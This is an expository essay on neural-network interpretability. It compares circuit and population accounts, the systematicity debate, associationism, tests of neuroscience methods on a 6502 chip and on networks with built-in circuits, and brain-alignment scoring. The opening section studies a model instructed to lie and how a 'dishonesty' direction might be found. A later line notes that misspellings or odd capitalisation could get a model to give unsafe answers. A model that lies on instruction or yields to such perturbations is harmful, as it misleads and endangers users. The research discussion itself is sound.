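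Suppose a model is told to deceive and says that the capital of France is Lyon. A proponent of the circuit view would want to know which attention heads carry the instruction forward, which units raise the score of "Paris" and which components then lower it. They would also want evidence that cutting a particular connection restores the right answer. A proponent of the population view would want to find a direction in the activations that separates lies from honest answers. They would want evidence that the instruction moves the activations along this direction and that moving them back restores "Paris".

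Both accounts could be true, since the components in the circuit might move the activations along the direction. But we could know the circuit for this lie without knowing whether the model lies about history or its own abilities in the same way. The direction may cover all of those lies, but we could find it without learning what produces it or how later layers get from it to the word "Lyon".

Zou and colleagues see more of a conflict than this. They think it unlikely that circuits could fully explain a network even in principle. Image networks and language models keep working fairly well after researchers remove entire layers, which they call incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. This goes too far, because a circuit with parallel routes can survive the loss of one, and a description of those routes would explain why. The findings do count against any description in which every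 part has one indispensable job. Zou and colleagues also complain that finding circuits takes a lot of manual work, which was fair in 2023 but doesn't show that circuits couldn't explain a network in principle.

Circuit descriptions also may not be unique. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) cites cases where different analyses of the same behaviour produced different circuits, and where disabling randomly chosen parts had an effect similar to disabling the supposed circuit. In some small networks, two algorithms seemed to be running at once.

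### What a direction has to do to count as a representation

The population view centres on representations, so it needs a standard for what counts as one. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three conceptions of representation. The loosest says that any internal state that carries information about something represents it. A stricter one requires that the information be relevant to the system's goals or in a format that later stages could use. The strictest requires that the system actually use the information.

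A brain or network can contain information that is hard to read out, or that it doesn't use. The retina's output contains an object's identity, but in a form too tangled for a simple linear readout to recover. While a rat looks for food in a maze, its brain might hold the texture of the walls in an easily readable form even though the rat ignores them. An accurate linear reading of "honesty" shows that the information is in a usable format. As with any probe, it doesn't show that the model uses the information, so researchers also have to intervene to test whether it does.

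Interventions that erase information can remove too little or too much. Davies and Khakzar describe experiments on BERT, a language model from 2018, in which researchers erased all the information about a grammatical property that a linear readout could recover from an early layer. Linear readouts could often still recover the property from later layers. For those properties, BERT must therefore have kept some of the information in a form that linear erasure did not remove. Non-linear erasure can remove more of it but may also damage other information, which makes it unclear which loss changed the behaviour.

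Some defenders of the population view set an even higher standard: a genuine representation must be able to be mistaken and to occur without its usual cause. Activity that appears whenever a monkey sees a picture of an aeroplane would also have to appear when the monkey, or at least a person, thinks about aeroplanes without seeing one. The same standard is useful for language models. If researchers find a direction using prompts that order the model to be dishonest, the direction might represent dishonesty or only the order. If it represents dishonesty, it should also be active when the model lies without being told to, and inactive when the model refuses the order and tells the truth.

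### A case in which the two analyses disagreed

Circuit and population accounts can give incompatible answers to the same question, as they did in a dispute about the prefrontal cortex. The dispute concerned a task in which a monkey sees dots that have both a colour and a direction of motion, and a cue indicates which of the two to judge. Theorists who built small circuit models by hand had mostly proposed that the cue inhibits the irrelevant information. Population analyses of the monkeys' neurons, and of networks trained on the task, found very little inhibition of this kind. Large networks seemed to solve the task in a way that small circuits could not.

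Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, tested this on a trained network of 50 units. They fitted a small circuit with eight nodes, two each for the cue, the colour, the motion and the choice. Each node corresponds to a pattern across all 50 units, so that

*y* = *Qx*

where *x* lists the activity of the eight nodes, *y* lists the activity of the 50 units, and each column of *Q* is one node's pattern. Unlike earlier population methods, theirs also required the nodes to influence one another through connections and to perform the task.

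The fitted circuit accounted for 96% of the variance in the network's activity on test data, and in it the cue did inhibit the irrelevant information. A good fit does not prove that the mechanism is right, so Langdon and Engel also used the circuit to make predictions. If *W* is the table of connections in the large network and *w* the table in the small circuit, the two should be related by

*QᵀWQ* = *w*

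This relation translates a change in one connection between two nodes into a specific pattern of changes across the 50-by-50 table. Langdon and Engel made those changes, and the network's choices shifted as the circuit predicted. They concluded that the earlier methods, which identify activity correlated with features of the task, tend to pick up patterns that don't affect behaviour.

Fitting the same model to recordings from monkeys revealed a similar inhibition. That result is less certain because nobody altered the monkeys' connections to test it. The method also benefits from a task with a few variables that are known in advance, and nobody has a list of the variables for a language model in conversation. Still, the successful explanation was a circuit whose nodes were population patterns. If the same holds in language models, researchers will need to find both the patterns and the connections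 between them.

### The parallel with the cognitive revolution

Davies and Khakzar compare the move towards studying the insides of networks to the cognitive revolution in psychology. In the 1950s the leading school was behaviourism, which held that stimuli and responses could explain what people do without referring to mental states. It gave poor explanations of language learning, problem-solving and working memory. In the 1960s psychologists turned to mental representations and the processes that operate on them.

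In this comparison, older methods of explaining AI correspond to behaviourism. A saliency map marks the parts of a picture that mattered most to a classifier's answer, and a counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Both relate a response to a stimulus. Once developers began to train general-purpose models by prediction, researchers became more interested in what a model had learned than in why it gave a particular answer. Davies and Khakzar divide the newer work into semantic interpretation, the study of what a model represents, and algorithmic interpretation, the study of what operations it performs on those representations. Cognitive psychologists needed both, because a list of representations doesn't show what happens to them, and a sequence of operations is hard to understand without knowing what they operate on.

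The parallel is only partly accurate. Behaviourists thought they could do without inner states, but few people who made saliency maps believed this, and Davies and Khakzar themselves call the two styles complementary. Researchers were also examining individual units in image networks at about the time the first saliency maps appeared. Psychologists in the 1960s had to infer mental processes from behaviour, whereas interpretability researchers can record and alter a network's internal processes directly.

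Interpretability also lacks an agreed theory like that of the cognitive revolution, which held that thinking is computation over symbols, and the networks it studies learn in a way that resembles the learning behaviourists described. This difference matters more for what researchers should expect to find.

### The systematicity argument

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks of simple units could not explain a basic fact about thought. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, defend the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

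1. Whoever can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". There are no "punctate minds" that grasp one of these thoughts and are stumped by the other.
2. This is true of so many thoughts, and of everyone, that it can't be an accident. A theory of thought has to explain it.
3. A symbolic system builds a thought from parts. It has symbols for John, Mary and loving, and arranges them as loves(John, Mary). Whatever enables it to do this also enables it to form loves(Mary, John).
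4. Its inferences are systematic for the same reason. The rule that leads from loves(John, Mary) to "someone loves Mary" replaces whichever name comes first, so it works for every name.
5. A network can represent "John loves Mary" by a pattern of activations in which no part stands for John. Nothing then guarantees that it can represent "Mary loves John".
6. A network can therefore explain at most how the brain implements a symbolic system. The symbolic system explains why the two thoughts go together.

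The argument is compatible with the claim that a network can behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas imagine a language with just four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A mind could store them as a list and use all four perfectly. But the list would not explain why every speaker has all four sentences and never just three.

Step 3 is weaker than it looks, because someone could write a symbolic system in which "John" may appear only in first place. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that this system needs an extra restriction, so symbolic systems are systematic "by default". The explanation then depends on a preference for simpler systems, and a defender of networks can appeal to simplicity too. A list is the simplest way to store four sentences, but with a thousand names and a thousand verbs the list would have a billion entries. Storing the parts separately is therefore an advantage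 for a network that has to generalise from limited data.

Paul Smolensky, who defended networks in the original debate, accepted that systematicity needed explaining and proposed networks whose patterns have parts. In a miniature version, John is (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1), and four units store who loves whom. Two of them hold the subject plus the object, and the other two hold the subject minus the object:

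| Sentence | Subject plus object | Subject minus object |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (4, 3) | (−2, 1) |
| Mary loves John | (4, 3) | (2, −1) |

No unit stands for John or for the role of subject, but half the sum of the two pairs gives the subject, and half their difference gives the object. Any network that encodes one sentence in this way can encode the other. So a population pattern can have the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, although in this case a designer built it in. Whether ordinary training also produces this structure is an open question.

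### Symbols as a description of the problem

*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* proposes that logic and grammar describe the problems people and networks have to solve, which is Marr's computational level, and that networks better explain how both approximately solve them. Fodor and Pylyshyn had also allowed that networks might implement a symbolic system, but they thought the symbolic account described the actual steps of thought. On the 2025 proposal, the steps are different, and the difference shows up in mistakes. For example, both people and language models are worse at judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion conflicts with what they know about the world. A system that used only the argument's form would not have this problem.

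The main evidence for the proposal is what networks can now do. Even in GPT-2, a model from 2019, about 67% of the generated sentences had a grammatical structure that no sentence in the training data shared. The proposal also explains where the systematicity comes from, since the people who wrote the training text followed the rules of grammars and programming languages.

However, earlier networks often failed to generalise systematically even when their training examples were perfectly systematic. Scale seems to help, or meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small tasks and so gets better at learning a new one from a few examples. Generalisation is still imperfect. As of 2025, odd capitalisation or misspellings could lead a language model to give an unsafe answer that it would otherwise have withheld.

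Goodale and Mascarenhas object that such evidence concerns behaviour and leaves the original question unanswered. They also dispute the behavioural evidence from a network that Marco Baroni and Brenden Lake, a co-author of the 2025 proposal, presented in 2023 as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. The network reads nonsense words and outputs rows of coloured discs. Some words name a colour, and others name an operation, such as repeating a disc three times. The network has to work out the meanings from a few examples and then interpret a new string containing a colour word that it has seen only by itself.

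One of the new strings, translated into English, was "red surround blue after blue thrice", where blue is the colour that appeared only by itself in the examples. The right answer is three blue discs followed by red, blue, red. Over all assignments of words to colours, the network gave this answer 46% of the time, or 64% when the order of the examples was shuffled. It had succeeded on "blue surround blue after blue thrice", which Goodale and Mascarenhas regard as almost the same problem. But the answer to that string is six blue discs, so the network would be correct even if it put them in the wrong order. The two strings are therefore not equally hard, and the earlier success was weaker evidence of systematicity than it seemed.

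Their other results don't depend on this comparison. Of 100 randomly generated strings, the network interpreted 51 correctly under every assignment of words and colours, 24 under some, and 25 under none. With the examples in a fixed order, accuracy on the "red surround blue" type of string was 62% when the held-out colour was green and 16% when it was yellow, though nothing in the task makes yellow special. The network could learn to repeat a disc two to eight times, the range used in its training, but not once or nine times. A version trained without rules of length four could not reliably handle them later.

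These are clear failures of systematicity, but in one small network with one training method, so they are weaker evidence about networks in general. Goodale and Mascarenhas mention that GPT-4 scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but that figure dates from 2023, and far more capable models have since appeared. No one has tested people on the new strings either. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and this would be easy to test. The symbolic account would gain support if people had no trouble, but if they struggled with yellow, or with four repetitions after practising three and five, the network would look like a good model of human thought after all.

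Interchange interventions on language models could also help decide between these accounts. A researcher could move the subject's pattern from "Anna loves Tom" into "John loves Mary" and see whether the model treats the result as "Anna loves Mary". If such swaps worked for any name in any role, including names that never had that role in training, the symbolic account would describe the model's own steps. If they worked well for common names and gradually worse for rarer ones, the 2025 proposal would fit better. If every sentence needed its own way of locating the subject, the model would be the kind of network Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind.

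At best, these results would show only that a particular model has reusable parts. Fully answering Fodor and Pylyshyn would require showing that some kind of training reliably produces such parts, and so does not produce punctate minds, which can think one thought but not closely related ones.

### The new associationism

Associationists hold that creatures learn by gradually strengthening and weakening links in response to experience. In Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner's standard 1972 model of conditioning, a cue gains strength in proportion to the gap between what happens and what all the cues together predicted. Suppose food counts as 1 and the learning rate is 0.2. The first time a dog gets food after a bell and a light presented together, each cue gains a strength of 0.2. On the next trial the cues together predict 0.4, so the gap is 0.6 and each cue rises by 0.12 to 0.32. If the bell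 already predicts the food perfectly, the gap is zero and the dog learns nothing about the light. A single artificial unit adjusts its weights by almost the same rule, as Rescorla pointed out.

Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, argues that the success of AI supports a modest version of this theory. Language models learn by correcting their predictions of missing words. Image generators learn to predict the random noise added to a picture. A chess program can learn to predict how promising a position is, using its own estimates from later in the game as targets. Each system uses the same learning rule, making small corrections to reduce an error. Many other theories posit a single kind of learning only at some level of abstraction (Bayesian ones, for example, say that all learning updates probabilities) and need different hypotheses for each domain.

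This weakens the old objection that associative learning is not powerful enough to produce structured thought, but it does not show that humans learn this way. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, denies that animals learn from examples with correct answers attached. Rothschild grants that this is probably literally true, but replies that experience can supply the answers, since what happens next shows whether a prediction was right. He also cites evidence that dopamine signals in mammals track the difference between expected and actual reward, much as the chess program's learning rule does.

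Rothschild qualifies his conclusion in several ways. Successful networks depend on built-in structure that no classical associationist imagined, such as attention heads. People may also be born with expectations about objects, numbers or other agents that a general learning rule then builds on. They do seem to have some such advantage, since a person learns a language from perhaps 10 to 100 million words, and language models trained on that little text are much less impressive than those trained on trillions. The case for a general learning rule would be much stronger if a network with no built-in knowledge of language matched children after the same amount of experience.

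Associative training can produce a network that doesn't work by association, which is the limit of associationism that matters most for interpretability. A language model learns slowly, through millions of small corrections, but once trained it can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt without changing any weights. Associationism could therefore be right about how a network learns even if the finished network uses symbols. Researchers have to examine the trained model to find out whether it stores "John loves Mary" as an item in a list or as a pattern with parts, because knowing the training procedure isn't enough to tell.

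## Testing the methods of neuroscience on machines already understood

Many of the methods for finding out how a trained network stores, say, "John loves Mary" come from neuroscience, where they are hard to check because nobody knows how the brain does most of what it does. Researchers can test the methods on a machine that people designed and fully understand, and see whether they produce the explanation its engineers would give.

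### The biologist and the radio

The idea goes back to the biologist Yuri Lazebnik. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he imagined his colleagues studying a radio with the methods of their field. As the blog post *can biologist fix radio* (2010) retells it, they sort the components by appearance, break some to see which stop the sound, and smash radios to see which parts end up near each other.

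These biologists would end up with a catalogue of parts and a list of the essential ones. The list doesn't help when a radio is silent because a tunable component has the wrong setting, since no part is missing or broken. Lazebnik's standard for understanding a system was being able to repair it. He thought that his colleagues could not fix the radio, and that biology needed a more quantitative language for describing how the parts of a cell signal to one another.

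### A processor with three behaviours

A radio is much simpler than a brain, so in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a real version of the exercise on the MOS 6502, the processor in early home computers such as the Apple I. A team called Visual6502 had already stripped the chip with hot acid, photographed it under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, connect. A simulator built from this wiring reproduces the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. This let Jonas and Kording record all of the chip's activity and simulate damage to any part of it.

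Their three "behaviours" were the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, so each behaviour was ten seconds of a game starting up.

Engineers explain the processor as a hierarchy. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The adder is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether seven standard analyses would lead towards this explanation.

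The tests began with the wiring diagram. An algorithm that neuroscientists use to sort cells into types by their connections divided the transistors around three registers into sensible groups. One group stored digital state, two groups mostly inverted signals, and another controlled when the registers exchanged data with a shared line. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so the groups reflected a mixture of local and wider wiring patterns, and in 2017 no algorithm could work out from such groups what the circuit computes. The wiring diagram was still essential because the simulator depends on it.

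Next they damaged the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the game still drew its first picture. Damage to 1,565 transistors had no effect, and damage to 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games and 186 for exactly one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

A neuroscientist with such data from an animal might wrongly announce that they had discovered a Donkey Kong transistor. Each transistor does a small job that any game can use, such as helping to add two binary digits. Suppose the damage makes the adder lose the carry from the fourth binary digit. Then 9 + 8 comes out as 1 instead of 17, but 5 + 2 is still 7. If only Donkey Kong needs a sum like 9 + 8 while starting up, only Donkey Kong fails. The transistor's function is carrying, so a fourth game that needed the carry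 would also fail.

The 1,565 transistors whose damage had no effect could mislead us too. Some may matter only later in a game. Others may be on most of the time anyway. Still others may do the same job as another transistor, and damaging one transistor at a time can't reveal this overlap.

Neuroscientists also measure a cell's tuning, which is how its firing rate varies with some feature of the stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched on, and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the pixel the game had just drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned, and some responded most to one particular brightness. Yet none of the five transistors whose tuning curves they present is directly involved in setting the brightness. The tuning probably comes from differences between stages of the game.

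Correlations among 64 transistors while the chip ran Space Invaders followed a pattern already found in neurons. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, yet a model that assumes independence badly mispredicts how often many of the transistors switch together. Some neuroscientists expect to learn from such statistics how neurons interact. The chip produces very similar statistics from simple interactions, so we can't learn much from them about what a system computes.

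The average activity in patches of the chip, which corresponds to what brain scanners and some electrodes measure, also looked like brain signals. Each patch had its own rhythms, and signal strength fell with frequency in roughly the pattern that neuroscientists often take as a sign that a brain is operating at a critical point. In the chip, the rhythms are by-products of the computation and give little information about where signals go.

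Granger causality estimates which regions influence which by testing whether the past of one signal improves predictions of another. The resulting diagram of the chip was partly correct. It showed that the instruction decoder affects the status bits and that the registers affect the accumulator, a special register. But the method missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers when the chip ran Pitfall, and for Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

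Finally, Jonas and Kording used dimensionality reduction to approximate the activity of all 3,510 transistors with six underlying signals, a number they chose because it gave the most interpretable results. When they compared the six with 25 signals whose purpose they knew, two matched the two phases of the clock, and another matched the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. Of the seven analyses, this one is closest to the population view, and it found variables that matter to how the chip works. But almost any processor has a clock and a memory, so we can't learn from these variables that this chip contains an adder, or how it decodes an instruction.

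### How far the result reaches

Jonas and Kording had complete data on the chip, so more data would not have helped. They partly blame their experiments, because a game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Lesions would have been more informative if the chip had only repeated a single operation, such as one sum. They also lacked a theory. Someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for an adder. Both problems are easier to fix in artificial networks than in brains, since a researcher can write prompts that call for addition and little else.

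A small team designed the 6502, while brains evolved and networks learn, which is an obvious objection to the comparison. Jonas and Kording concede this and add that neurons are noisy, work in parallel on a much larger scale and have far more inputs than a transistor's three terminals. They argue that most of these differences make the chip easier to analyze, and they see little reason to expect the same methods to reveal more about a brain.

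This reply works well for tuning curves and rhythms, but less well for lesions. A game is a program on a cartridge, and a processor can run any program, so no transistor could be specific to Donkey Kong. A trained network, however, holds its abilities in its own weights, and one of its parts might well serve a single ability. The chip example shows that a lesion's selective effect isn't enough to establish that a part does this, but not how often the inference would be wrong in a network.

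### Trained networks as the test bed

In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay (2022) argues that trained networks are better than a processor for testing these methods. The networks don't have to work like brains. A useful tool should reveal something about two species that solve the same task differently, and a network can be treated as another species if its activity meets the tool's assumptions. Networks of units that sum weighted inputs meet many of these assumptions. But they lack noise and, usually, natural rhythms, so methods that analyse regional activity are hard to test on them. Researchers have complete access to a network, so they can't blame a failed explanation on a part they didn't record.

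Lindsay and David Bau of Northeastern University made the same case in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023). According to The Transmitter, Lindsay has since proposed uniting the disciplines that study brains and AI systems into one field, "neural systems understanding", and she expects neuroscience to gain the most from it.

The difficulty is that nobody knows how a trained network really works, so there is no answer to compare the results with. Lindsay regards this as an advantage. Analysts who know the answer may be guided by it and then credit the method, and artificial test data tend to contain the tidy mechanisms that people already expect. In place of a known answer she would use further experiments, and grade each method by how far it gets:

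1. The results are null or impossible to interpret.
2. They give some intuition, but nothing precise enough to act on.
3. They suggest a definite experiment.
4. The experiment confirms what the analysis suggested.

Researchers could test demixed principal component analysis on a network that recognises handwritten digits in pictures with different kinds of visual noise. The method tries to separate the activity that varies with the digit from the activity that varies with the noise. If it fails, it stays on the first level. If it succeeds, the next step is to remove the noise-related activity and see whether the network recognises digits better. Lindsay wants researchers to choose the methods and networks in advance and publish every outcome, including failures.

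Her standard has two weaknesses. Several explanations may predict the same improvement, so a method can reach the top level with one that is wrong or incomplete. A null result may mean either that the method is poor or that the network has no short explanation to find, as Lillicrap and Kording suspect of many networks. Distinguishing these two cases requires testing the method where the answer is already known.

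Experiments on trained networks have already produced some useful warnings. Lindsay cites studies in which the strength of single units' tuning mattered much less to performance than neuroscientists would have expected, and stronger tuning sometimes went with worse performance. Measures of similarity between networks and brains need tests too. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) ask whether a good match with recorded neurons would validate the right model.

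### Networks with an algorithm built in

Researchers can test a method of analysis on a network whose workings they already know. They write a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and a tool called Tracr compiles it into a transformer's weights. One such program outputs, at each position in a text, the fraction of the letters so far that are x, so "x a x x" gives 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. A correct analysis of the compiled network should find the parts that mark each x and average the marks.

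Unlike trained transformers, though, compiled ones have mostly zero weights and activations, and no superposition. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore used the compiled models as templates for training new transformers with the same circuits. They built on an existing method, interchange intervention training, which rewards a network when swaps in designated parts change its output as expected from the algorithm.

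Other parts of the network can interfere with this method. Suppose the network should compute 3*x* + 2, and a designated unit does so, but two other units add *x* and −*x* to the output. For *x* = 1 the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. If we replace the designated unit's activation with the one from *x* = 4, the output is 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as it should be. But if we replace only the activation of the unit that adds *x*, the output is 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, although this unit isn't supposed to matter. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in output when they swap activations outside the circuit.

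The 16 networks Gupta and colleagues used in their comparison passed both kinds of test perfectly on validation data, and their weights were distributed much like those of ordinary trained networks. The known circuits may still be slightly wrong. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some parts outside the circuit affected the output, though they note that many researchers consider this kind of ablation unreliable.

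They then compared several automatic methods of finding circuits. ACDC tests connections one by one, replacing each connection's signal with its signal from another input and dropping the connection if the output barely changes. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects of all these replacements at once from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. A variant with integrated gradients averages the gradients at several points between the two inputs. Subnetwork probing trains a mask to hide as many components or connections as possible while preserving the output.

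ACDC and the integrated-gradients variant of attribution patching did best, and plain attribution patching did poorly. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing on components, whereas an earlier study that used circuits people had found by hand could not establish which of the two was better. There were exceptions, including one network on which every method except plain attribution patching outperformed ACDC.

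The scores in this comparison measure the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen true connection above a randomly chosen false one. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, reran the methods on 16 networks, 15 of them from InterpBench, and found that a method can score high and still make many errors. In the median network, only 5.7% of the connections belong to the circuit, so 1,000 connections would include 57 true ones and 943 false ones. A method could rank 47 false connections above every true one and still score 0.95, but only 10 of its top 57 connections would then be true.

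Tan and colleagues also tested two methods of their own, a network trained on other networks' known circuits and an adaptation of a tool called PGExplainer. Both had median scores of about 0.95. The table shows each method's median score over the 16 networks when the method could return no more connections than the true circuit has.

| Method | Returned connections that are correct | True connections returned |
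|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 71% | 56% |
| Attribution patching | 60% | 59% |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients | 58% | 58% |
| Network trained on known circuits | 53% | 46% |
| Adapted PGExplainer | 50% | 49% |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 50% | 47% |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 50% | 36% |

On tiny networks that each perform one simple task, the best methods typically miss about two in five of the true connections. Letting a method return more connections reduces the number it misses but adds more false ones. When Tan and colleagues let the integrated-gradients method return a tenth of all connections, those connections usually included the whole circuit, but only about 29% of them belonged to it.

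Redundancy is one likely source of error. Let δ be the change in performance when a researcher disrupts a set of connections. Tan and colleagues define the interaction of two connections as

*I*(*e*₁, *e*₂) = δ(both) − δ(*e*₁) − δ(*e*₂)

If either of two routes is enough to produce the output, disrupting one has no effect and disrupting both causes total failure. With total failure counted as 1, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. Any method that scores each connection alone will rate both routes as useless. ACDC would remove the first route and keep the second, which would then be necessary, so it would report only half of the mechanism. The single-transistor lesions on the 6502 also miss transistors that can substitute for each other.

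The true circuit in an ordinary language model is unknown, so researchers usually check whether a proposed circuit reproduces the model's behaviour when the rest of the model is disrupted. Tests on the networks with built-in algorithms show that this check is weak. Subnetwork probing on connections preserved behaviour almost as well as ACDC (0.952 versus 0.956, where 1 is ideal), but the circuit it proposed typically contained less than half of the true one.

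The ranking of the methods is less certain than their general level of error. Plain attribution patching did poorly in 2024 but is near the top of the 2026 table, and when Tan and colleagues calculated the ranking scores at more thresholds, ACDC rose to first place. Gupta and colleagues found that their training had left the networks with very small gradients, which might put some gradient-based methods at a disadvantage they would not have on ordinary networks. Of 30 further programs that Tan and colleagues tried to build into networks, 21 produced networks that did not reproduce the program's behaviour. The benchmark therefore favours algorithms that are easy to train into a network, which could also affect the results.

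A poor result on these networks is more informative than a good one. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that uses larger models, notes that tasks with hand-crafted circuits are relatively simple, and Gupta and colleagues say that a method that fails on their networks can't be expected to work on the most advanced language models. They also couldn't test sparse autoencoders, because a network with one task has too few features to show superposition. For ordinary models, the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) found no accepted measure of whether an explanation is faithful or complete, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists evaluation as an open problem. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a transformer trained for real use.

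## Comparing network activity with brain recordings

Researchers have no known circuit against which to check an explanation of an ordinary trained network, but they can compare the network with the brain, which also recognises objects and understands sentences. They give a network and a brain the same pictures or texts, record the activity in both, and calculate a brain-alignment score, which measures how similar the activity is. If a high score meant that the two systems worked in the same way, findings about a brain region would also help explain the network layer that matches it.

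### Encoding models

An encoding model predicts the brain's responses from the network's activations. For a monkey looking at pictures, the steps are:

1. Show the same pictures to the monkey and the network. Record the response of each neuron and the activation of every unit in one layer.
2. On some of the pictures, fit a linear regression. It gives each unit a weight, so that the weighted sum of the activations comes as close as possible to the neuron's response.
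3. Keep the weights fixed, predict the neuron's responses to the remaining pictures, and compare the predictions with the recordings.
4. Repeat this for every neuron and layer, and report a summary such as the median score of the best layer.

Suppose a layer has two units and the fitted weights are 0.5 and 2. A new picture produces activations of 4 and 3, so the predicted response is 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 8 spikes. If the neuron fires 7 times, the error is 1. Some researchers score the predictions by their correlation with the recordings. Others use

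*R*² = 1 − (model's mean squared error) / (mean squared error of always guessing the training average)

If guessing the average gives a squared error of 10 and the model's squared error is 8, then *R*² is 0.2, and the model explains 20% of the variance.

The test on held-out pictures is essential because the regression often has more weights than data points. One experiment in a widely used language dataset has 384 sentences, while a layer of the language model GPT2-XL has 1,600 activations, each with its own weight. A regression with that many weights could match the training sentences perfectly even if the activations were random numbers. Researchers penalise large weights to limit this, but testing on new stimuli is the main safeguard.

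Brain recordings are noisy, so no model can predict them perfectly. Researchers therefore estimate how much of the variance any model could explain, and often report a model's score as a share of this "explainable" variance. A model that scores 100% may explain only a small part of the total variance.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs no fitted weights. It compares two systems by whether they treat the same pairs of stimuli as alike. If *x*ᵢ is the pattern of activity for stimulus *i*, and *r* is the correlation between two patterns, the dissimilarity of stimuli *i* and *j* is

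*d*(*i*, *j*) = 1 − *r*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Two activity patterns have a dissimilarity of 0 if they rise and fall together across the units, 1 if they are unrelated, and 2 if they are opposite. The researcher computes the dissimilarity for every pair of stimuli, once in the network and once in the brain, and then compares the two lists of values.

Four stimuli give six pairs. Here is how a network and a brain might rank them, with 1 for the most similar pair:

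| Pair | Rank in the network | Rank in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 1 | 2 |
| car, truck | 2 | 1 |
| dog, car | 3 | 3 |
| cat, car | 4 | 4 |
| dog, truck | 5 | 6 |
| cat, truck | 6 | 5 |

The Spearman correlation measures how well the rankings agree. With *D* for the difference between a pair's two ranks and *n* for the number of pairs, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*D*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 4) / (6 × 35) = 0.89

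This method doesn't require matching units to neurons, so the two systems can differ in size, but it does require choosing a measure of dissimilarity. Suppose three pictures produce the patterns A = (1, 2, 3), B = (2, 4, 6) and C = (1, 3, 2). A is more like B when measured by correlation (a dissimilarity of 0, against 0.5 for C), but more like C when measured by straight-line distance (1.4, against 3.7 for B). Grujičić and Illari complain in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics* that neuroscientists seldom justify this choice carefully, although it can change how similar two systems appear.

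The choice of stimuli can also mislead. A network that distinguishes only fur from metal could rank these six pairs much like a brain that distinguishes animals from vehicles. The score would be high because all the animals pictured have fur and all the vehicles are metal.

### The findings and the inference from them

In the 2010s, neuroscientists found that networks trained only to name objects could predict responses in the visual cortex of monkeys. The networks' successive layers tended to match successive visual areas, though their training did not require this. Nancy Kanwisher of MIT told The Transmitter that she found it astonishing that a computer program and a brain "end up with similar solutions to a similar problem".

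The website Brain-Score, launched in 2018, has ranked more than 200 vision models. The differences between their scores are often tiny, so the top model may not be much closer to the brain than the others. Han and colleagues tested 15 image networks in 2023, including convolutional ones, which apply the same small filters all over a picture, and transformers, which use attention. For three of the four visual areas, the scores had standard deviations of only 0.016 to 0.023, on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction. The exception was V1, the first visual area of the cortex, where one group of networks clearly did better. Their designers had copied known properties of V1.

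The best-known result for language dates from 2021, when Martin Schrimpf and co-authors tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings from people reading or listening (recounted in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024). GPT2-XL did best and accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one dataset. Because this model learned by predicting the next word, Schrimpf's team took the result as evidence that the brain may do the same. Models with random weights also scored surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer architecture itself is brain-like.

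Evelina Fedorenko, who also worked on the 2021 study, and her students then tested which properties of a sentence affected the match. They altered the sentences they gave to the models but kept the same human recordings. According to The Transmitter, dropping "the" from "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dogs" hardly affected the match. Changing the sentence to "The quick brown jump foxed over the lazy dogs" affected it a great deal, although the grammatical pattern is the same. The match therefore seems to depend more on the meanings of words than on grammar.

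All these studies use the similarity between two systems' activity to infer something about how the systems work. That inference is valid only if systems that work differently get lower scores, and if the brain activity that the network predicts is the activity that produces seeing or understanding.

### Putting a known network in the brain's place

Han and colleagues tested the measures by replacing the brain with an artificial network, much as Jonas and Kording had replaced it with a microprocessor. They used six designs: three convolutional networks, a recurrent network (CORnet-S, which has feedback connections), a transformer, and MLP-Mixer. They used activations from one design in place of brain recordings, then compared how well all six designs matched them. The candidate with the correct design was usually a copy trained from different random starting weights.

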